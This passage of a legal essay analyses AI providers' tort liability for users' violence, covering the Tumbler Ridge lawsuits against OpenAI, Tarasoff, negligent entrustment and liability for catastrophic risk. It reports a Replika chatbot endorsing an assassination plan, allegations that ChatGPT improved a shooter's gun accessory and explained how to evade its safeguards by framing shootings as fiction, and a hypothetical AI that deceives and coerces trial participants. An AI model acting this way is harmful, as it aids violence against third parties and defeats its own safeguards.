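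A rule that attributed knowledge to a company only when its system had acted on the dangerous information would answer those examples. It would not cover a spam filter, which sorts a message without helping to carry out what it describes, or the box for delivery instructions, which does nothing. It is harder to say when a model has understood something. The model may treat a real threat as fiction, or lose track of a remark made weeks earlier. Asking it afterward what it knew would not settle this, since it might make up a plausible account.

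Singapore's highest court considered a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at prices far from the market rate. To decide whether one party knew of a mistake when no human had been involved in the trades, the court examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. The same approach would help AI providers, because before release developers know only that some users will misuse a model, and that kind of knowledge was insufficient in *Smith & Wesson*. But the programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge had suggested that the law might develop differently for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

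American courts will probably be slow to treat a company as an accomplice because of what its software processed. They have less reason to hesitate in a negligence case, where victims need to show only that a reasonable provider would have recognized the danger. If the model's reply repeats the man's purpose, that is good evidence that the provider could have detected it automatically, whether or not a court thinks a model can know something. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule would also avoid that question, because it depends on how the model behaved and not on what anyone knew.

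Plaintiffs seem aware that they can sue without proving that the company knowingly helped. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reviews three suits against OpenAI over users' deaths, one involving a man who also killed his mother. The theories it lists include strict products liability, negligence and wrongful death, none of which requires such proof.

### From an innocent question to a stated plan

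In the easiest version of the invented case, the man asks one question that a chemistry student might ask, and the model answers accurately. Nobody could infer a crime from this exchange, and a human expert who gave the same answer would not be an accomplice. The provider's legal position is at least as good as that of the Utica sugar sellers, because Hand assumed that they knew about the stills.

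Suppose he returns every evening for a month, reports what went wrong and gets corrections, but never explains why he wants to succeed. If he is working with an ordinary material that hobbyists also use, his persistence resembles a large order for sugar. But if hardly any private person could lawfully use the result, it resembles Tate's orders for morphine, and an experienced chemist reading the exchange would probably be alarmed. An aiding-and-abetting claim would still be weak without proof that somebody at the company understood what he was doing, but the length and direction of the conversations would help the victims show that the provider was careless.

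The customer might also lie. If he says he is a safety inspector and the model answers on that basis, treating the provider as knowing what the model was told would not help the victims, because the model was told only the cover story. A merchant whose clerk was deceived would not be an accomplice either. The victims would have to argue that the provider should have checked the story.

In the last version, the man says that he plans to kill people at a particular place, and the model keeps correcting his mistakes. A human adviser who did this would be liable under almost any version of the law described here, even if he didn't know the date, since *Taamneh* does not require an accomplice to know every detail of a plan. A merchant whose clerk heard the same words and completed the sale would face a serious risk of liability. Unless an employee had read the exchange, the provider's best defense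 against a claim of aiding and abetting would be that it did not know about the plan, and the outcome would depend on whether the judge accepts the comparison between the model and the clerk.

The model might also encourage him. In the British case of *R v Jaswant Singh Chail* (2023), which Krook describes, a young man told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." He was later caught in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a human who had said these things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The result could be the same for a human under American law, since under *Taamneh* shouting "Kill him!" during an assault can be substantial assistance. But the judge in Chail's case did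 not decide whether the chatbot was culpable and did not focus on Replika's liability.

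## One-time sale and continuing service that can be monitored

A provider that did not know about a customer's plan may still have been able to discover it. The merchant in the invented case cannot follow what the man does after the sale, but the provider of a hosted model receives every message he sends. With each message, it has another chance to refuse his request, suspend his account or call the police.

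This weakens two of the reasons behind the fertilizer decisions. Russell stressed that ICI knew nothing about the bombers, and Roth noted that the fertilizer makers had no control over their product after the sale. Neither point helps a provider whose own systems flagged the killer. But a large provider receives far more conversations than its staff could read, so software scans them and passes a few to human reviewers. The provider also controls only its own service. It can stop helping the man, but it cannot take away his guns or what he has already learned.

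### Open-weight release as the nearest match to a sale

The developer of an open-weight model gives up nearly all of this control. When someone runs a downloaded copy on his own computer, the developer never receives his messages and has no account to close. If his victims complain that nobody noticed what he was planning, the developer can answer, as the merchant would, that it had no way to see what he was doing.

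In other ways the developer has even less control than the merchant. A merchant meets his customers and can turn them away, and if he hears that criminals are buying a chemical, he can stop selling it and the supply will eventually run out. A developer that posts a model online usually supplies anyone who wants it, and taking down the download page leaves every existing copy working and available to be copied again. Most of the developer's chances to take care therefore come before release, when it can test what the model does once someone has removed its safeguards. A court could sensibly follow the fertilizer cases in holding that the developer had no duty to watch its users, and still ask whether it should have released the model.

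Some arrangements fall between a one-time sale and a continuing service that can be monitored. If another company hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it, that company can monitor its customers even though the developer cannot. A provider may also supply its hosted model to the maker of an app without learning who the app's users are. The provider might then be able to block a dangerous answer but be unable to tell the police who asked for it.

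### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The main test of what a hosted provider must do with its control is a group of lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) puts the number of injured at around two dozen.

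In a letter dated February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

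She then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her, and the company discovered the account only after the authorities had released her name. O'Leary added that under its newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it were discovered today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

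The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the company's investigators concluded the user was a credible threat to real people. The investigators allegedly advised the company to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but senior staff overruled them. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the claim concerns two employees who had reviewed the account.

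In the later complaints, the plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, for the decision, and say that Altman ratified it. They allege this "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations did not influence it. In his published statements, Kwon does not directly address whether reviewers recommended a report, which may matter more to the victims' case than Lehane's role.

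The two sides also describe the messages differently. The Government of British Columbia (2026) called them "explicit, flagged threats", while OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible and imminent plan. *Mother Jones* magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised a gun accessory the shooter had made and suggested improvements. It also reported that the chatbot told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's service helped a user whom its staff judged dangerous enough to ban, either before or after the ban. No court has yet decided whether any of this happened.

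### The lawsuits so far

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (Fortune, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Seven suits followed in California in April, with claims that included aiding and abetting and failure to notify the police. On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had left mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

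British Columbia itself sued OpenAI on September 21. Its complaint repeats the allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

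In September, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. It argued that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also said that the California court could not compel much of the evidence on causation (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). The plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs.

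On November 18 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on more basic grounds, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as it protects books and video games. It denies a similar duty in the Florida State University suit that Law360 covered, but in the 41 suits it can hardly say that no one at the company had looked at the shooter's account.

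In the newest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the chat records sealed and ordered their release on December 8, except for messages about weapons and explosives and some other narrow redactions. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts companies from disclosing users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the act applies, it lets a company tell American authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life.

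The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable, and Corley had not ruled on either request for dismissal by early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that the plaintiffs planned to file new complaints quoting the conversations at length. The shooter exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs will have ample material. The new complaints could require OpenAI to rewrite its motion.

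### Tarasoff and the duty to protect strangers

California recognizes exceptions much like Oklahoma's to the rule that nobody has to prevent another person's crime. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a defendant can have a duty if it helped create the danger or has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known case about a special relationship with an attacker. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. At the psychologist's request, campus police briefly detained Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned the woman,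 Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he determines, or by his profession's standards should determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous. Depending on the facts, this duty could require him to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. He owes the duty to a stranger because of his relationship with the patient. The court recognized that therapists often predict violence wrongly, but it required only ordinary professional skill in making the prediction. It also held that a patient's interest in confidentiality gives way when someone else is in danger.

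Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, relies on *Tarasoff* to argue that OpenAI had a duty similar to a therapist's, because ChatGPT served as something like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but if Stacey is asking the court to extend the reasoning of *Tarasoff* to a new relationship, his argument does not depend on OpenAI holding a license.

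The details of *Tarasoff* are more useful to OpenAI than the licensing point. The campus police knew about Poddar's threat and had spoken to him, yet the court held that they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. OpenAI can argue that its reviewers were more like those officers than like the psychologist, because they checked flagged messages for signs of danger and were not treating anyone. Stacey can answer that the officers, unlike OpenAI, did not run the service in which the patient was confiding.

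Later California law also limits the duty to cases with a recognizable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a youth who had said he would kill some young child in the neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, because the threat covered too many possible victims for a warning to do much good. A 1985 statute protected psychotherapists from liability unless a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The students and staff might count as identifiable victims if the shooter named her school, but the plaintiffs' position is much weaker if she wrote only about shooting people. A report to the police would still have been more useful than a general warning to parents in Alameda County, because the police could have visited one known person.

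The plaintiffs can avoid the special-relationship requirement by arguing that OpenAI helped create the danger. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, takes roughly this position when he contrasts ChatGPT with a Google search for a gun shop and says the chatbot was "helping plan murders" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). According to Corley's order, a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

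The plaintiffs can bring a claim about what ChatGPT wrote without showing a special relationship, but OpenAI could raise the First Amendment defense. Although a claim that OpenAI should have called the police has little to do with the chatbot's speech, it requires a special relationship or some other source of duty. The plaintiffs would be safest arguing both, and the chat records will affect which is more convincing.

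### Negligent entrustment

A second doctrine, negligent entrustment, makes a supplier liable if it provides an object to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. The usual example is a man who lends his car to a drunk friend.

Some states apply the entrustment doctrine to sales. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother called a Missouri gun shop, told the manager that her daughter was severely mentally ill, and begged him not to sell her daughter a gun. Two days later the shop sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it within about an hour. The shop argued that an entruster must keep some right to control the object, which a seller gives up. Missouri's highest court held that supplying the object was enough and let the mother's entrustment claim go ahead.

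*Delana* is a better precedent for victims than *Gaines-Tabb* because the seller had been warned about a particular buyer. It also shows that even a one-time seller can be liable after such a warning. A hosted provider that has been warned is in a worse legal position than that seller because it supplies the customer again with every answer. It also has the continuing control that some states still require.

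The doctrine fits the Tumbler Ridge facts only in part. OpenAI stopped supplying the first account once its staff had judged it dangerous, but supplied the second without realizing who was using it. Having "reason to know" something generally means having facts from which a reasonable person would infer it, and does not include a duty to look for those facts. OpenAI had such facts about the first account, but it is not publicly known whether it had enough information to connect the second to the same person. A second difficulty is that the doctrine covers physical objects, and a judge might not extend it to a subscription. An ordinary negligence claim that OpenAI should have had better checks on returning users avoids both difficulties.

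### What the ban proves

If a bar throws out a man who has been threatening another customer, and he waits outside and attacks her, few people would say the bar was wrong to throw him out. But they might well ask why the staff didn't call the police. A ban from an AI service likewise raises the questions of whether the ban was a mistake and whether the provider should have reported any danger it had noticed.

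A person who undertakes to protect others can be liable in tort for doing it carelessly, but usually only if he made the danger worse, took over somebody else's duty to the victims, or led people to rely on him. On one view, OpenAI took on such a responsibility to the public when it reviewed the account and banned it. But the residents of Tumbler Ridge did not know about the ban, so they cannot have relied on it, and closing the account did not obviously make them less safe than leaving it open. The plaintiffs might argue that the ban drove the shooter to an account nobody was watching, but she could have opened a second account anyway.

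The ban is therefore a weak basis for a legal duty. It helps the plaintiffs mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew, because a company that bans a customer for violent activity after a human review normally has some concern about violence. It is also evidence of care, since OpenAI did more than a provider that ignored the warning. If a court treated every ban as creating a duty to call the police, providers would have a reason to ban fewer people.

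O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account may be less damaging than it looks, because federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence. The aim is to keep companies from being afraid to improve. But the letter says that OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. If OpenAI had already adopted the broader criteria before the shooting, the rule might not apply, and the plaintiffs could ask why it had not reviewed old bans. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the AI minister wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year.

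Even a provider that had a duty and broke it can win on causation. The plaintiffs must show that a report to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later. The police might have visited the house and left without grounds for an arrest, or they might have removed weapons or brought in a mental health team. OpenAI's argument about evidence in British Columbia therefore matters beyond the choice of court. Causation is also harder to prove here than in a claim that one answer from the model made the attack possible.

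### Chemical sellers that have to report

Some chemical sellers monitor their sales more closely than the invented merchant does. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/1148 controls chemicals that people can use to make explosives, including some ammonium nitrate products. Members of the public cannot buy the most dangerous ones without a license. Sellers must also watch for suspicious transactions and report them to a national contact point within 24 hours of judging them suspicious.

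Under the regulation, a purchase may be suspicious if the customer cannot give a plausible reason for wanting the product, asks for an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on paying in an unusual way, such as with a large amount of cash. A seller that refuses the sale must still report the attempt, because the buyer may go to another shop. OpenAI's ban in the Tumbler Ridge case resembled refusing a sale without reporting the attempt.

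The sellers in the American fertilizer cases had no duty to report suspicious transactions. Under the European rules, a fertilizer seller that noticed something wrong and kept quiet would be breaking the law. What the analogy implies therefore depends on the country, so a lawyer who compares AI providers to chemical suppliers has to say which country's suppliers she means.

The regulation would need adapting for AI, though. It covers a fixed list of substances that few private customers need, and a sale is a single event that a clerk can assess. No equivalent list exists for dangerous conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about school shootings may be a teacher, a novelist or a frightened student. The regulation also requires a report to the authorities and leaves penalties to each country, but it does not itself give victims a right to damages. It is better evidence that legislatures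 can require sellers to report than that an American judge should create the duty.

### Privacy and false alarms

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, and a provider that looks for killers has to search everyone's conversations. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled users about outside companies reading millions of private conversations without their consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Other suits accuse OpenAI of doing too little with what it read. The privacy complaint is partly about honesty, and a provider can reduce that problem by telling users plainly when people will read their messages.

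Clearer notice does not solve every problem. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, so the rule might lead to more violence. The same could happen with a person who describes violent fantasies to a chatbot because he wants to stop having them. After the shooting, experts urged caution as the Canadian government threatened a new law (BetaKit, *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued for openness about companies' practices rather than more reports to the police (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Openness would let outsiders judge a company's threshold for reporting, but it would not by itself have alerted police to the shooter.

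Even accurate monitoring can flag mostly harmless people when very few users are dangerous. Suppose a service has 500 million users, and 500 of them are planning serious violence (these figures are invented). Its software detects 90 percent of the 500 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of everyone else. It would then flag 450 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people flagged would be a real threat, and a law that required a report on each would give the police far more reports than they could investigate.

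Human review changes the result considerably. If reviewers clear 99 percent of the harmless users and keep 90 percent of the dangerous ones, about 5,400 people remain, of whom 405, or roughly one in thirteen, are dangerous. A quiet police inquiry may be worth making at those odds, but an armed raid on thirteen homes to find one attacker would be hard to defend. Reviewers would also have to read half a million conversations to narrow the group this far.

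The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to report every flag than against a duty to act when a reviewer concludes that someone is dangerous. If the allegations are true, a reviewer had reached that conclusion in the Tumbler Ridge case. A jury would still have to guard against hindsight, because it would hear about the one account whose user committed a massacre and perhaps nothing about thousands of similar accounts whose users did not.

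### Whether liability rewards providers for not looking

If a provider owes a duty only when it knows of a threat, the easiest way to avoid the duty is to avoid looking for threats. OpenAI's position would be easier to defend if it had never looked at the account. A company could cut its review team, delete conversations quickly, or encrypt them so that its staff cannot read them. Some of these choices also protect users' privacy, so it is hard for a court to tell whether a company made them for its users or to avoid liability.

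Online services already face this problem. A federal law requires them to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. Some large companies search on a vast scale anyway, while others do little. A duty based on knowledge therefore does not make every company stop looking, but it allows the least careful ones to avoid looking.

Courts could reduce the legal advantage of not knowing about a threat by asking what a reasonable provider would have noticed. *Tarasoff* did this for therapists, who are liable for dangers they should have recognized as well as those they did. The same test would let a jury find an AI provider at fault if it had no monitoring and missed an obvious threat, while a provider with a good monitoring system could defend an honest mistake. The test would be harder to apply to AI providers because they have few professional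 standards that a jury could use, whereas therapists had them in 1976.

A statute could set the standard in advance. According to the recitals to the European precursor regulation, an online marketplace should not be liable under the regulation for missing a suspicious sale if its detection procedures were appropriate, reasonable and proportionate. A similar rule for AI could require a basic level of monitoring, define when staff must call the police, and protect providers that follow it from lawsuits over threats they miss. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canada to bring chatbots under its planned online safety law. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the present arrangement leaves people who profit from the product in control of its safety systems. His objection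 applies to a reporting threshold that a company writes for itself, as OpenAI did. A threshold set by law would at least let a court judge the company's conduct against something other than the company's own policy.

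## Whether the scale of possible harm changes the comparison

Chemical suppliers and AI providers also differ in how many people one customer might kill with their products. A buyer of common chemicals can destroy a building, but some experts fear that a customer could use an AI model to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. If they are right, an AI provider may have to take precautions that would be excessive for a fertilizer company, and it may be unable to pay for the harm if those precautions fail.

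### Recorded losses and projected ones

The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, injured several hundred more and did damage commonly estimated at about $650 million.

The figures for AI-enabled catastrophes are projections, and some are only illustrations, not forecasts. Weil, writing in Noema, imagines an AI system that kills one million people, about 6,000 times as many as died in the Oklahoma City bombing. Ramakrishnan uses property damage of $1 trillion and $5 trillion in an example about incentives. No attack known to have involved AI has killed anywhere near a million people. Past biological attacks have been much smaller too. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Cyberattacks have done more financial damage. NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate.

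The projections are still worth taking seriously because a fertilizer bomb explodes once, while a contagious disease or a self-replicating program can spread far beyond where an attacker releases it. But this is a difference between kinds of attack, not between AI models and chemicals. If the man in the invented case used a model to plan a shooting, he would probably kill fewer people than the Oklahoma City bombers did, so arguments about scale would not help his victims.

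### The Hand formula

Scale matters in a negligence case mainly when the court decides whether the defendant breached its duty of care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand set out what is now called the "Hand formula". Under it, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

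Suppose a provider can buy a safeguard for $2 million that cuts the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a reduction of 1 in 20,000 (all figures are invented). If the attack would do $1 billion of harm, the safeguard is worth $50,000, and the provider can reasonably do without it. If the attack would do $1 trillion of harm, the safeguard is worth $50 million, and skipping it is careless. The safeguard is worth its price once the harm exceeds $40 billion.

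Applying the formula to a mass killing requires putting a dollar value on each death. American transportation officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, the Oklahoma City bombing cost nearly $3 billion, and the formula would not require this safeguard against another attack of the same size. At the same rate, a million deaths would cost about $13 trillion.

The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the safeguard reduced the risk by a hundredth as much, it would be worth only $500,000 against a $1 trillion attack. Weil answers a similar objection by pointing out that any program to reduce AI risk, including regulation, relies at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk. But a jury has to apply its estimate to one company after an attack, which may then look inevitable even if it was very unlikely.

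### A provider that cannot pay

In a large enough catastrophe, the provider, like the killer, would be unable to pay the damages. Suppose the company considering the safeguard is worth $10 billion and can lose no more than that. If the safeguard lowers the chance of that loss by 1 in 20,000, it is worth $500,000 to the company, even if it is worth $50 million to the public. A company that cared only about money would not spend $2 million on it. As Weil argues in Noema, a company that is already bankrupt has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

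The largest developers are worth many times $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion would value the safeguard at $25 million and buy it. But it would still refuse to spend $30 million on a safeguard worth $50 million to the public.

These calculations assume strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives to a company facing insolvency, because taking care may free it from liability altogether. In the example, the $10 billion company has an expected loss of $1 million without the safeguard. Buying the safeguard halves that loss under strict liability, and eliminates it under negligence if a jury would then find the company careful. The incentive doubles to $1 million, but the safeguard still costs $2 million.

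One of Ramakrishnan's examples has a similar limit. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $10 million to lower the risk to 1 percent, $50 million to lower it to 0.5 percent, or $200 million to lower it to 0.1 percent. He says negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose one of the two better programs. But after the $10 million program, the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, so it would not spend another $190 million even to escape liability completely. It might pay for the middle program if a jury would accept that as reasonable care. But a jury applying the Hand formula would not accept it, because the best program costs $150 million more and prevents another $800 million in expected harm.

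Ramakrishnan also expects a company's lawyers to have less influence under strict liability than under negligence, a point that does not depend on these figures. Under strict liability, they could not tell managers that better testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin, as they can under negligence.

### Making the seller answer for the rest

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks sellers should generally pay for the misuse of their products, because they can do more than the public to prevent it through design. The seller could then recover the money from the wrongdoer, so for small harms the wrongdoer would end up paying. The rule matters most for products, such as guns, that let someone do far more damage than he could ever pay for. In those cases, Wentworth would make the seller responsible for most of the damages. The seller would have to know its customers and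 in effect insure everyone else against them. Wentworth would consider a product that could not cover this cost too dangerous to sell.

This argument applies equally to the chemical merchant and the AI provider, so anyone who accepts it should think the fertilizer cases were wrongly decided. Holding sellers liable would also give the victims in the invented case a defendant who could probably pay. Wentworth denies that such liability amounts to a ban. He expects sellers to raise their prices, and thinks a product that does much more good than harm would stay on the market.

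Critics object that although a design change can prevent many accidents, a determined criminal will look for a way around it. They also ask whether Boeing should have paid for the attacks of September 11, 2001, since the hijackers used its aircraft. Liability for one such event could bankrupt a company whose products do far more good than harm. Wentworth's rule also does not fully cover harm that exceeds the seller's wealth as well as the killer's.

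### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil tries to close that gap by making companies pay for catastrophes that have not happened. If an AI system caused a harm that its developer could afford to pay for, but the way it happened suggested that the system could easily have caused a much larger one, the developer would owe punitive damages on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer would therefore pay for the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens, while it still has the money.

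Weil's example concerns a system that misbehaves, but his reasoning could extend to misuse. If someone used a model to develop a contagious weapon and only a few people fell ill, those people could argue that the provider had risked an epidemic. Survivors of a shooting usually could not make a similar argument, because a shooting seldom comes close to causing far greater harm.

Current law is an obstacle to such awards. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law review article, adds that no precedent bases punitive damages on risks that never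 materialized. It concludes that legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

Weil also concedes that his plan works badly if near misses are unlikely, because companies could expect never to pay. A company might learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk in place. He would therefore make the award larger the more that precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another uncertain quantity.

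Wentworth rejects punitive damages almost entirely. He wants a seller to pay for the harm its product does and then decide whether to keep selling it, and he thinks any larger penalty works like a ban. Weil could answer that the damages he proposes also make the seller pay for harm, since they match the expected cost of the catastrophe.

### Insurance on the nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what American nuclear power companies would owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance up to the limit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for events in which frontier AI causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would be liable without proof of carelessness, but only up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance. Other companies in the supply chain would not be liable.

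A liability cap can make more money available for compensation if it is set well above a company's wealth and the company must carry insurance to match. Trout points out that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. In the safeguard example, suppose the law required $200 billion of coverage. The safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payout on a $1 trillion attack by $10 million. The insurer could then discount the premium by several million dollars, which would give the company a reason to spend the $2 million that the safeguard costs. If the attack happened, the public would still bear $800 billion of the loss.

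Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators, who could inspect developers, fund safety research and advise on preventing losses, as nuclear insurers do. The nuclear industry's own safety body once helped get a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sharing with the company's board the warnings the two had ignored. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents, with the companies' own money at stake.

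Kierans and colleagues note that the nuclear liability cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the size of an accident. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks regulators know how to make reactors safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and suggests that it would mainly reduce the amount of AI development. Weil might welcome that reduction if the risks exceed the benefits.

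Insurers might refuse to cover such risks at any price a developer could afford. They have no record of AI catastrophes to use in calculating premiums, and one event could produce claims larger than an insurer's reserves. Trout proposes a cap partly for this reason. He expects insurers to pool their capacity, and would have government cover the losses that no private insurer could. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. If no insurer would cover a model and investors would not put up enough capital instead, the company could not release it. An insurer's refusal would then work like a regulator's veto, but the insurer would base its decision on its own likely losses, not on the model's value to the public.

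### Scale as a reason to call AI a product

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, New York University law professor Sharkey (2024) argues that because AI can cause harm on a massive scale, courts should treat it as a product and allow products liability claims. She says products liability has grown in response to such technologies. *MacPherson* extended a manufacturer's duty when cars brought new dangers, and courts later adopted strict liability for defective goods as mass production spread.

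When the definition of a product does not settle a case, courts should consider the policies behind strict liability, according to the American Law Institute's summary. Mass production matters to those policies because a company that sells the same product to many people can test it once and spread the cost of injuries across its prices. One court treated navigation charts as products because they reached users without individual tailoring. Sharkey thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini resemble off-the-shelf goods, since everyone starts with the same underlying system. A model that a developer has adapted to one law firm's past work looks more like a service. But a California court refused to treat social media platforms as products partly because each user's experience was different, and a chatbot's replies vary at least as much.

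Sharkey's argument would help victims bring a products claim, but to win they would still have to show a defect. She reports that most courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to the Hand formula. Fertilizer makers won in *Gaines-Tabb* and *Arcadian* even though fertilizer was clearly a mass-produced product.

She would also place liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. She cites a U.S. Supreme Court decision under which equipment makers could be liable for not warning workers about asbestos in parts that other companies added later. That principle partly conflicts with the raw-material rule in *Arcadian*. But warnings help workers who want to avoid asbestos, and they would not protect anyone from a user who intends to kill. Victims of misuse would need a court to go further and require safeguards.

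### What scale does not establish

A larger harm makes it easier to show that a provider should have taken a precaution, but no easier to show that the precaution would have prevented the attack. In the safeguard example, the case for breach is overwhelming if the harm is $1 trillion. But the safeguard would still have prevented only half of the attacks, which is not quite enough to prove causation without evidence about the particular attacker.

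The size of the harm doesn't make a crime more foreseeable. A court that followed *Gaines-Tabb* might find a catastrophic attack less foreseeable than a small one, because fewer criminals could carry it out.

Another objection is that the fear of enormous damages may suppress useful models. Ramakrishnan warns that even negligence liability could do this, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes. The Hand formula can account for this loss if the burden of a precaution includes what lawful users lose. Suppose the $2 million safeguard also blocks questions from virologists, who lose help worth $60 million. The total burden is then $62 million, which exceeds the $50 million benefit, so a reasonable provider could leave the safeguard out. But this protects useful models only if juries count lawful users' losses.

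### Statutes and bills on catastrophic harm

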